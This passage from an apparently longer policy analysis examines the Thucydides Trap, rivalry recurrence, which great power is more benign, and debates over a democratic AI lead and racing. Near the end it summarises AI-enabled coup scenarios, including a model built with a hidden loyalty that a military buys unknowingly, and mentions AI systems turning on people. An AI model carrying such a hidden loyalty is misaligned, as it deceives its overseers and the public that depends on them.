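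Twelve of the 16 cases ended in war, a rate of 75 percent. Even if the cases were independent and a fair sample of history, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. They are not independent, because the two world wars account for three of the 12 wars. They are probably not a fair sample either, because historians remember a rise that ended in war more readily than one that did not. If the list includes every war but only four of 20 peaceful cases, the true rate is 38 percent.

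Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, criticised Allison's work for selection bias, unclear definitions and omitted variables, and considered each problem enough to invalidate any prediction. Allison had already conceded much of this. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison acknowledged in an appendix to his book that the set of cases is too small to support claims about regularities. Allison wrote there that he meant to explore a phenomenon. That is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't support quoting 12 out of 16 as the odds of a war with China.

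Deciding which state was rising is difficult too. Allison's file lists Germany as rising against Britain before 1914, but the German army's leaders were at least as worried about Russia, which they expected to be too strong to beat within a few years. On that view, Germany was about to be overtaken and fought a preventive war, meaning one started because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The file also lists Japan as a rising challenger to the United States in 1941, when Japan's economy was perhaps a fifth the size of the American one. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the file in 2025 found that the project never formally defined "rising" or "ruling" in measurable terms and settled disagreements by consulting one multi-volume history. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page, the team is still assembling measures of national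 power.

The New York University group also objected to using war as the outcome and would have measured the quality of relations between the two states instead. The Cold War would look different by that measure. Allison counts it among his four peaceful cases, although it brought four decades of hostility and came close to nuclear war at least once.

With so few cases, other explanations fit about as well. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, an article in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, sorts the same 16 cases by whether the rivals had alliances. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. But if the 12 wars fell at random among the 16 cases, a gap at least this large would appear about 12 percent of the time, so the alliance explanation has no firmer basis than Allison's.

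In *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan (2021), a political scientist at the University of Colorado, charges supporters of power transition theory and the Thucydides Trap with misused analogy, selection bias and poor measurement. Specialists debated his 2020 book on the subject in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). In the book, he argued that scholars divide states into satisfied and revisionist ones, or equal and dominant ones, more or less arbitrarily. Two reviewers who defended power transition theory replied that he had overlooked much recent work, and one complained that putting the theory alongside Allison's book would discredit decades of better research. One of these defenders granted, however, that the field has still not fully worked out how to measure a state's dissatisfaction. This is a serious gap, because without such a measure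 the theory cannot be used to identify beforehand which rising powers are dangerous.

Chan also worries that the theory could be self-fulfilling. If officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe that a transition means war, each side will interpret the other's moves as steps toward war and prepare for it. This would be path dependence through hostile beliefs, and the theory would be one of the early events.

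### Three explanations of the same pattern

Nobody in these debates seriously denies that conflict keeps recurring between the same pairs of states. This could be because earlier conflict causes later conflict, as path dependence requires, or because some pairs have a lasting quarrel over a province or rank. Long runs of conflict could also arise by chance, and scholars could then have labeled the pairs that had them as rivals.

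Chance alone can produce a long series of disputes between two states. Suppose 1,000 pairs of states each have one dispute, and after every dispute each pair has a 50 percent chance of another. About 31 pairs will reach a sixth. Those pairs would look locked into rivalry to someone who studied only them, but their chance of a seventh dispute would still be 50 percent. Erik Gartzke and Michael Simon made a similar argument in 1999, comparing enduring rivalries to the "hot hand" that basketball fans see in a player who has scored several times in a row. Researchers can test this by following every pair from its first dispute onwards. If chance alone explains the repeated disputes, the probability of another will stay the same as disputes accumulate.

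A rising probability would be evidence against pure chance, but would not show that disputes cause further disputes. The probability could also rise because pairs with a lasting quarrel are more likely to reach a sixth dispute, and so make up a growing share of those still in the sample.

The Pólya urn shows how serious this problem is. Suppose history has no effect, and each pair of states has its own fixed chance of a hostile act, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaged over all pairs, the chance of three hostile acts in a row is 1/4. Among pairs that have had three, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. The urn gives the same numbers, and a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that the two match for every possible sequence. If real rivalries behaved like the ordinary urn, no one could tell from a record of when states clashed, however long, whether earlier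 clashes had affected later ones.

Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as the order of events. In both the ordinary urn and a world of fixed chances, only the number of past clashes helps predict the next one, not their timing. In reality, the risk of a new dispute falls with each year since the last one, so the simplest version of the lasting-quarrel explanation is wrong. But a quarrel that fades for reasons unrelated to the clashes would produce the same decline.

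Researchers can also measure the supposed cause directly and hold it constant. Colaresi and Thompson did this for repeated crises in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002) and reported that, among rivals, earlier crises still raised the risk of later ones. Such studies can control only for causes that researchers have thought to measure. In 2012, Andrew Owsiak instead studied neighbours that settled their borders and found that they had fewer militarised disputes afterwards. This suggests that the territory mattered more than the accumulated hatred, but governments willing to sign a border treaty may already have been on better terms.

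The best test would use an accident that happened early in a relationship and was unrelated to the underlying causes of hostility, such as a leader's sudden death or a warship that happened to miss an enemy fleet. If pairs of countries that had bad luck at the start were still more hostile decades later, their history would have to be the reason. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this kind of design in 2009 to compare countries whose leaders died in assassination attempts with countries whose leaders survived. But great powers have had very few such accidents. The present evidence suggests that lasting quarrels explain much of the recurrence and that past crises add to it, though there is no reliable estimate of how much.

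### The United States and China

Whether a power transition between the United States and China has happened depends on how power is measured. On the Correlates of War project's index, which combines population, steel, energy use and military strength, China overtook the United States in the 1990s. Measured by economic output adjusted for local prices, it did so in the mid-2010s, and at market exchange rates it still hasn't. If the index is right, the two countries have spent some thirty years in what Organski considered the danger zone without a war. Chan's book also describes the evidence that China wants to overturn the existing order as inconclusive, and the United States under Donald Trump's first administration as the more revisionist of the two.

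The United States and China look worse when measured against the steps to war. The United States has no territorial claim against China, but it arms Taiwan, and treaties commit it to defend Japan and the Philippines, both of which dispute islands or reefs with Beijing. The two countries have had repeated crises over Taiwan since the 1950s. By Diehl's definition they were not in an arms race in 2025, because neither had raised military spending by 8 percent a year for the previous three years. But military budgets largely leave out the AI build-out, because companies rather than armed forces pay for most of it. Miller argues more generally that an arms race today would not take the form of simple spending, manpower or ships.

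His figures of 21 and 8 percent are averages over rivals of every size since the nineteenth century, most of them without nuclear weapons, so they don't give the odds for the next crisis over Taiwan, either. Senese and Vasquez also found their own pattern weaker once nuclear weapons existed.

Thompson and his colleagues record two strategic rivalries between the United States and China. The first ran from 1949 to 1972 and included direct fighting in Korea, where hundreds of thousands of soldiers died. The second began in 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Despite the war in Korea and two decades without diplomatic relations, the two governments spent the 24 years between these rivalries trading, sharing intelligence about the Soviet Union and, for a time, cooperating on weapons. They left the first rivalry when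 the Soviet Union had become the greater threat to both, and entered the second a few years after the Soviet collapse. Changing threats explain this sequence more easily than a track that neither country could leave.

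## What makes one great power more benign than another

Other countries have a stake in a great-power rivalry only if the two rivals would treat them differently. Premise 2 of the argument for staying in the competition is that they would, because one is more benign than the other. But a power can treat its citizens and allies well while bullying a weak state that has something it wants. Anyone who calls a power benign therefore has to say whether they mean toward its citizens, its allies, weaker states, its rivals or later generations.

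A power's reasons for behaving well also matter. Its leaders may mean well, or they may fear what voters, courts, allies or a rival would do if they behaved badly. Foreigners may not notice the difference until the constraint disappears.

### Supplying what other countries need

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needs a leader. He blamed the lack of one for the depth and length of the Great Depression, since Britain could no longer lead and the United States was not yet willing to. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) lists the three tasks Kindleberger had in mind for a leader: keeping a market open to other countries' goods, lending abroad in bad times, and providing emergency funds in a crisis. He regarded the resulting stability as a public good, meaning that countries benefit whether or not they pay for it, and that one country's benefit leaves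 no less for the rest. On this account, we can judge how benign a leader is by its tariffs, its loans and the share of the costs it pays.

Self-interest alone can be enough for a leading country to pay for stability. Suppose stability costs 30 and is worth 100 to the world. A country that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 40, so it would pay the full cost. If its share falls to 20 percent, it gains only 20 and stops paying, even if its leaders are as well-meaning as before.

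The leader may also force others to contribute. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. In the example, a leader that makes the others contribute 25 of the 30 still leaves them 35 better off, because their benefit is 60. If it uses the same power to take 70 from them, they would be better off without it. Coercion alone therefore doesn't show that a leader is harmful, since the leader may provide more than it takes.

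Snidal pointed out that both strands assume the issues at stake are public goods, and that open trade fits that description badly because any country can shut out another's products with a tariff. Some critics concluded that an open world economy does not need a hegemon and may even suffer from one. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought these critics overstated their case. According to Cohen, British scholars suspected that the theory mainly reflected American academics' preoccupation with their own country's place in the world.

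### Holding back

Other writers look at what a strong state refrains from doing. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) considers a state that has just won a major war. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its temporary strength to build institutions that will outlast that strength. To get weaker states to join, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, so it accepts limits on its own power, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. A constitution similarly makes losing an election bearable, because it stops the winner from using one victory to take everything.

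Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more believable. His main evidence is the American record from 1944 to 1951, when Washington led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. He finds that Britain used institutions much less when it led the world in the nineteenth century.

He concedes that the United States tried to tie down other states while leaving itself as free as possible. How the leader acts when an institution gets in its way is a better test than the number of institutions. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting them, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to win the Security Council's approval. These institutions discouraged the United States from acting alone but did not stop it.

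Kagan's *The Benevolent Empire* (1998) made the case for American leadership more bluntly, answering complaints of American arrogance with the question "compared with whom?" Kagan thought Americans had come to see their own prosperity and freedom as dependent on other people's, and that this enlightened self-interest came close to generosity in practice. The United States had rebuilt its economic competitors after 1945 and risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect allies.

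What makes one great power more benign than another is the right question to ask about premise 2, but Kagan hardly tries to answer it. He says only that one cannot easily imagine China, Germany, Japan or Russia using such power in a more enlightened way than the United States. Maynes (1998) questioned how benevolent a hegemony would be if its supporters proposed to achieve it through a massive increase in military spending. Kagan himself later rejected the idea of an innocent American past, describing the early United States in The New Republic as an expansionist power from the start (Kagan, 2006). His 1998 argument concerns the half-century after 1945, so the two essays are compatible, but together they suggest that the United States has behaved benignly only in some periods and towards some people.

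### What the democratic peace covers

People who expect a democracy to be the more benign power often appeal to the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have rarely or never fought wars against each other. The possible exceptions are few and debatable. India and Pakistan both had elected governments during the 1999 Kargil War, for example, although Pakistan's army seems to have run the operation largely on its own.

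Political scientists disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. Voters may dislike paying for wars, leaders may carry habits of compromise into foreign policy, or an open political system may make threats and promises easier to believe. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa suggested in 1995 that shared interests may explain the peace instead. They found no significant difference in how often democratic and other pairs of states fought before 1914, and a clear one only after 1945, when most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union.

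The democratic peace, whatever its cause, is a finding about pairs of democracies. Most studies find that democracies fight about as often as other states do, but they fight non-democracies. Michael Doyle, who revived interest in the subject in 1983, argued that liberal states are often aggressive and imprudent towards governments they regard as illegitimate. The democratic peace is therefore a reason for Canada or Japan to feel safer with a democratic leading state. It gives a weak dictatorship and the people who live in one little reason to feel safer, and it gives the United States and China none in dealing with each other.

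### Whether the form of government matters

The structural realist John Mearsheimer thinks that great powers in the same position behave similarly, whatever their form of government. He argues that the United States conquered its way across North America, pushed European powers out of its hemisphere and then explained its conduct in the language of liberty. If he is right, a Brazilian or an Indonesian has little reason to care which power wins, though an American may still want the United States to.

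The record of American interventions gives him some support. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 secret and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Some of the targets were elected governments, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Dov Levin counted 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which Washington or Moscow tried to influence a foreign national election, and the United States was responsible for 81 of them. But this count makes the Soviet Union look less intrusive than it was, because it had no need to influence elections in the countries where it had abolished competitive ones.

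Chinese officials describe the United States as the threatening power and China as the benign one. In February 2023 China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a long list of American wars, coups, sanctions and financial pressure. Chinese leaders have promised for decades that China will never seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever became a bullying superpower, the people of the world should help overthrow its government, but in 1979, under his leadership, China invaded Vietnam.

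Chinese scholars have their own theories of benign leadership. In *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), Yan Xuetong distinguished three kinds of leading state, drawing on the philosopher Xunzi. A humane authority wins followers by moral example, a hegemon relies on strength and keeps its word to allies but offers others no such assurance, and a tyranny relies on force and deceit. Yan urged China to aim for humane authority. His account of a hegemon resembles critical American descriptions of the United States.

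Many of the facts on both lists are true, so self-flattery doesn't fully explain the disagreement. China rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, much as the United States had rejected the World Court's 1986 ruling on its intervention in Nicaragua. The two sides mostly disagree about which facts to count and what to compare them with.

### Britain in the nineteenth century

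Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, after its ships had carried more than three million Africans across the Atlantic. Over the next sixty years its navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain an average of about 1.8 percent of its national income a year, mostly because its sugar colonies lost business to rivals that still used slaves. That is more than most rich countries now spend on foreign aid. Strategic self-interest doesn't explain the campaign well, and Kaufmann and Pape credit a religious movement that held the balance of power in Parliament.

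After a Chinese official confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium from drug dealers in 1839, Britain sent a fleet to fight on the dealers' behalf, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade. A motion to censure the government over its China policy failed in the House of Commons by only nine votes, but the people of China had no say in that vote.

British rule in India shows even more clearly that political constraints mainly benefit people who can vote. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873, the official Sir Richard Temple imported rice and almost nobody starved, but his superiors criticised him for spending too much. After a larger drought in 1876, he cut rations to about a pound of grain a day for men doing heavy labour, while merchants kept exporting grain to Europe. At least five million people died. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy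 with a free press has had a major famine, because governments that face voters and newspapers act in time. Britain had elections and newspapers, but starving Indians could not vote out those responsible.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Kagan treats its refusal to build an empire in these years as unique in history, and this is the best evidence for premise 2. The Americans did not attack the Soviet Union to keep their monopoly. When Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, they supplied the city by air for almost a year.

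American restraint with nuclear weapons began only after victory in 1945, since the United States had used its first available bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed at least 110,000 people. Its nuclear monopoly also gave it limited power. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. Perhaps the Americans held back because they could not have won without heavy losses.

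The following years offer better evidence of American intentions. By 1954 the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and some officers argued for a preventive war before the gap closed. President Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected preventive war. Fear for Europe was still a reason for restraint, so this does not prove good character, but a government bent on domination would have found the opportunity hard to refuse.

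People outside the main contest fared worse. In 1946 the US Navy moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll off their islands to test atomic bombs there and let them believe they could return. Radiation has kept the community away ever since, apart from a failed resettlement in the 1970s. The islanders had no vote and no army, and the US government didn't need their cooperation in anything else.

### The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe

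The Soviet army drove out German occupiers who had murdered millions of Eastern Europeans, so in 1945 many people in the region had reason to be grateful. Within about three years, Moscow had put communist governments in power in most of the countries its troops had entered. It also took whole factories from the part of Germany it occupied as compensation for the war.

The Soviet Union later became a fairly generous leader by the public goods measure. In the 1970s it sold oil to its allies well below the world price, which some economists estimate cost it tens of billions of dollars. Its allies' citizens would have given up cheap oil for the freedom to leave, which is a good reason not to judge a hegemon only by what it provides.

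Postwar Germany was close to an experiment, since both superpowers occupied parts of the same defeated country. Nearly three million people moved from East Germany to the West between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built a wall to stop them. Their choice is evidence that doesn't depend on any historian's point of view. The superpowers also reacted differently when an ally wanted to leave. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. In 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops invaded, killing about 2,500 Hungarians.

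Mearsheimer could answer that losing Hungary threatened Moscow more than losing French bases threatened Washington. He could also point to Guatemala, where the Americans had helped overthrow an elected government two years before the invasion of Hungary, and where some 200,000 people later died in a civil war. The difference between the superpowers was very large in Germany but much smaller in Central America. Washington needed willing allies in Western Europe and thought it could manage without them in Guatemala, so the constraint of needing allies probably explains more of this pattern than national character does.

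The ranking of the United States, the Soviet Union and Victorian Britain depends on the standard. The United States ranks well above the Soviet Union on the freedom of its main partners. On deaths among foreigners under their control, Victorian Britain looks worse than the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, because of the Indian famines. Counting deaths among the Soviet Union's own citizens changes the order again, since millions of them starved in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Britain might rank first for sacrificing its own wealth to help strangers, which few great powers have done.

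### What a lead does to its holder

Kagan noticed a problem for his own argument when he wrote that the Soviet Union's existence had disciplined Americans and made them see the benefits of a generous foreign policy, and that this discipline had since gone. If competition made the United States benign, victory would make it less so, which removes one reason to want it to win.

The years after the Cold War partly support this worry. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 of those years, a much higher rate than in its earlier history. The war in Iraq alone killed more than 100,000 civilians. Unmatched power made the United States more warlike, but it did not annex territory or stop China from growing rich, and no great powers fought each other in those years.

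A leading state's government can also change. Researchers at V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that collects expert judgments on political systems, score countries from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index. The index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965. In 2025 alone, the country fell from 20th to 51st of 179. Its score for congressional limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 that year, while its score for judicial limits fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

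Other measures show a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, the United States dropped from 84 to 81 out of 100 on Freedom House's scale and from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's, according to figures collected by the Pew Research Center. V-Dem's experts may be overreacting to a single dramatic year, or they may have missed some of the decline because they reassess elections only in years when a country holds them. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, calls the American midterm elections of November 2026 a critical test.

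China still scores among the lowest countries on V-Dem's index, so the United States remains clearly ahead in how it treats its own citizens. But Ikenberry's argument depends on domestic checks that make a democracy's promises believable to foreigners. If Congress no longer restrains the president, allies have less reason to trust an American commitment to use a lead in AI with restraint.

Foreigners' opinions have moved even further. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, report a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May. More people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 countries, and the reverse was true in six. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median favourable rating of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while China's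 rose from 32 to 46. Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, attributes the change more to a decline in America's appeal than to a surge in China's. The United States and Israel launched a war against Iran during the survey period, as Michigan Public (2026) noted, which may have lowered the American ratings.

These surveys measure reputation, which can reverse in three years and is therefore a poor guide to how a country would use a lead lasting decades. Which country looks better also depends on the question. A median of 39 percent said the US government respects its own people's freedoms, compared with 26 percent for China's. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China.

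People also often think better of the great power that is farther away. Canadians and Mexicans preferred China, while Indians, Japanese, Filipinos and South Koreans preferred the United States. Pakistan, which borders China and relies on it against India, is an exception. There, 90 percent had a favourable view of China and 15 percent of the United States. In Israel the figures were 19 and 81 percent. Many Israelis would probably accept premise 2 with China as the less benign power, while many Pakistanis would probably say the United States is the less benign one.

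## Whether it matters which country leads in AI

Victorian Britain and the Soviet Union could control people only where they had soldiers, officials and informers. If AI systems did much of that work, the country that led in AI might control far more people, and a modest difference between two great powers would matter more than it does today.

### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known case for wanting democracies to lead in AI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do. He expects AI to improve health almost everywhere but sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace. It can help either side in a conflict, and better surveillance and propaganda are especially useful to autocrats.

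He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until giving up the competition was better for them than facing a superior enemy. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

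Amodei gave his reasons more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, for example, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and its security forces did not shoot. Amodei fears that armed drones would fire on a crowd like that. He also describes a system that reads everyone's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government, and a personal AI agent that shapes its user's opinions over many years.

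The same tools could work against other countries. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect them, since powerful AI might find their submarines or disable their warning satellites. A takeover by propaganda might never reach a moment at which threatening nuclear war made sense. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend against such tools. And because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever is ahead might pull further away. (Whether a lead would really be decisive is a matter for "Why a state may be unable to stop alone".)

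Amodei's argument is stronger for people outside China than for those inside it, although he writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The Chinese government could still surveil its own citizens with AI systems slightly older than America's. Amodei also warns that several evenly matched powers could each repress their own populations, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A democratic lead would help people in China only if the coalition could persuade or force Beijing to treat them better, and he says little about how it would do so.

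Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail in June 2026. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join if they met the standards. Amodei thinks the stakes are high because a country three years behind in AI might be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

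His company has pressed the same view in Washington. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. A policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026 adds that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but people outside the company also want a democratic lead. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to secure one with its allies.

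### A system that nobody controls

Leading does not help a country that cannot control the AI it has built. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the coalition strategy is fundamentally flawed whichever country one prefers. He calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. Mateusz quotes this passage in a post on the case for racing, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, and explains that both sides lose because each cuts corners on safety to finish first.

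Amodei says there is a real risk that AI systems could turn on people, and that it is hard to address. But he denies that this outcome is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. He says the usual argument assumes that an AI system pursues one narrow goal, whereas researchers at Anthropic have found that models take on many humanlike motives from their training text.

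Who leads could also matter if some builders are more careful than others. A careful leader could use part of its lead to take precautions, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but this answers Tegmark's argument only if the lead is long enough.

Some dangers would also cross the coalition's borders. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would harm people regardless of their government's alliances. A coalition cannot easily inspect the laboratories of countries it shuts out, and those countries have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if the worst dangers arrive within a few years, as he expects, the coalition would have to deal with them while China was still outside.

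### Conduct at home and conduct abroad

In February 2026, Robert Wright asked in his newsletter Nonzero whether American dominance would be good, setting aside the dangers of racing. He granted for the sake of argument that China's political system makes a Chinese lead worrying. But he thought foreigners should judge a country by how it treats other countries, and his test was whether it obeys the United Nations Charter's ban on unprovoked attacks across borders.

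By his count, the United States has broken that rule repeatedly, including in Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. He also listed the American attacks on Iran in June 2025 and on Venezuela in January 2026. China, he wrote, had not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He doubted that a visitor from another planet would obviously name China if asked which country would do more damage with power over the whole world.

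Wright's record is better evidence than a constitution of how a country treats foreigners, but it compares a state that could send its forces anywhere with one that, until recently, could not. China might behave differently if it had an overwhelming lead. His test is also poorly suited to the most likely war, a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and most governments do not recognise the island as a state, so an attack on its 23 million people might not count as an assault on a sovereign country. The count leaves out smaller clashes too, such as the 1988 fight over a reef in which Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese.

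Amodei and Wright are partly concerned with different victims. Amodei worries most about people who live under an autocracy, or who might if AI helped autocracies extend their reach. Wright worries about people in countries that a great power attacks or blockades. A Uyghur could be right that China has treated them worse than the United States has, and a Venezuelan could be right that the United States has treated them worse than China has.

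Current Affairs objects to the particular government that Amodei's work would strengthen. It says he is handing terrible power to the American military under a president who has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another. A defender of the coalition can answer that presidents leave office, but that answer works only if a president with such AI systems would still have to leave.

### Rule by a few inside the leading state

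Amodei takes this danger seriously. In his January essay, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools take so few people to operate that a small group might get around those safeguards.

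*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, and the army might buy the model without knowing this. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup. Only the third requires a large gap between the best AI and everyone else's, but countries that race to lead in AI are trying to create such a gap.

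Mateusz also warns that a race might shift power to a small group in the government and its allied companies, and so erode the democracy it was supposed to protect. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a partial precedent. It was so secret that Harry Truman learned its purpose only after he became president. American democracy survived, and Congress gave control of the bomb to a civilian commission in 1946. But AI could help a president find and arrest dissidents, which an atomic bomb cannot do.

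The safeguards Amodei proposed in June 2026 would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and give a court or legal panel the means to switch off those used abroad. They would also stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law, and give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do, because he thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of the technology.

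If safeguards like these decide how a lead turns out, they may matter more than which country has it. Defenders of an American lead can reply that the safeguards are hard to separate from the country. American courts and voters can still limit their government, while no Chinese court or legislature can limit the Communist Party. That advantage depends on the state of American institutions when the lead arrives, and by V-Dem's scores those institutions are weakening. So anyone who wants the United States to lead because it is a democracy has as much reason to press for these safeguards as for chip controls. But in a race, politicians are likely to treat the safeguards as delays.

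### Whether a lead would spread the leader's values

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, wants the United States to prevail but doubts that a technical lead would be enough. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways the rivalry could determine which values AI serves. One country might get so far ahead that its values spread with its power. Each country might instead build its values into products and compete to sell them. Or the rivals might gradually agree on shared controls, as the superpowers did for nuclear weapons. Drexel thinks American politicians focus far too much on the first possibility.

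Drexel thinks a lasting lead is unlikely because Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months and spend much less. Values also don't spread by themselves. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but the Chinese government made it a powerful tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Chinese rules now require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems are spreading in poorer countries. The United States has no comparable plan. Drexel even suspects that American AI, with its faked videos and finely targeted political messages, weakens democracy more than it strengthens it. He wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

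His history gives good reason to doubt that winning the technical race would make the world more democratic, but less reason to think that losing it would be safe. China could resist the internet's values because it controlled its own territory and no foreign power could overrule it. A country on the weaker side of the military gap that Amodei describes might not have that choice. Drexel thinks such a gap is improbable, but his estimate depends on AI not greatly speeding up its own development.

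A lead that large would also frighten other governments. Structural realists expect states to arm and form alliances against any state that becomes too strong. Few did so against the United States after 1991. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that its lead was too big for others to challenge. Stephen Walt had argued earlier that states respond to threats rather than to strength alone. On Walt's view, a leader could avoid this reaction by behaving well.

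But Amodei's strategy would be a hard test of good behaviour, since Beijing would know in advance that it will have to give up competing or face a superior foe. Great strength also doesn't guarantee obedience. In 1998, at the height of its relative power, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. If other countries similarly ignored its rules for AI, it might have to choose between tolerating this and threatening force. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is meant to avoid that choice, and it would probably work better on undecided countries than on China.

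### A break-even example

In the calculation from "The argument for staying in the competition", the leading state wins if it races and loses if it stops, but neither outcome is certain. In a more realistic version, a future led by the more benign power is worth 1, a future led by the less benign power is worth *b*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. All the other numbers here are invented.

Suppose that restraint gives the more benign power a 50 percent chance of leading and carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing raises its chance of leading to 80 percent but the risk of catastrophe to 15 percent. Then:

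- Racing is worth 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2*b*).
- Restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*b*).

Racing and restraint are equally good when *b* is about 0.67. If the less benign power would be a terrible leader, with *b* at 0.2, racing is better, at 0.714 against 0.570 for restraint. If it would be only somewhat worse than the other power, with *b* at 0.8, restraint is better, at 0.855 against 0.816. So two people who agree on which power is more benign and on every probability can still disagree about racing, because they differ on how much worse the other power would be.

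The break-even point moves a long way when the other inputs change. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Racing is better if *b* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe | 0.25 |
| Racing raises the chance of leading only to 60% | 0.26 |
| A lead by the more benign power has a 30% chance of turning into rule by a few, also worth *b* | 0.59 |

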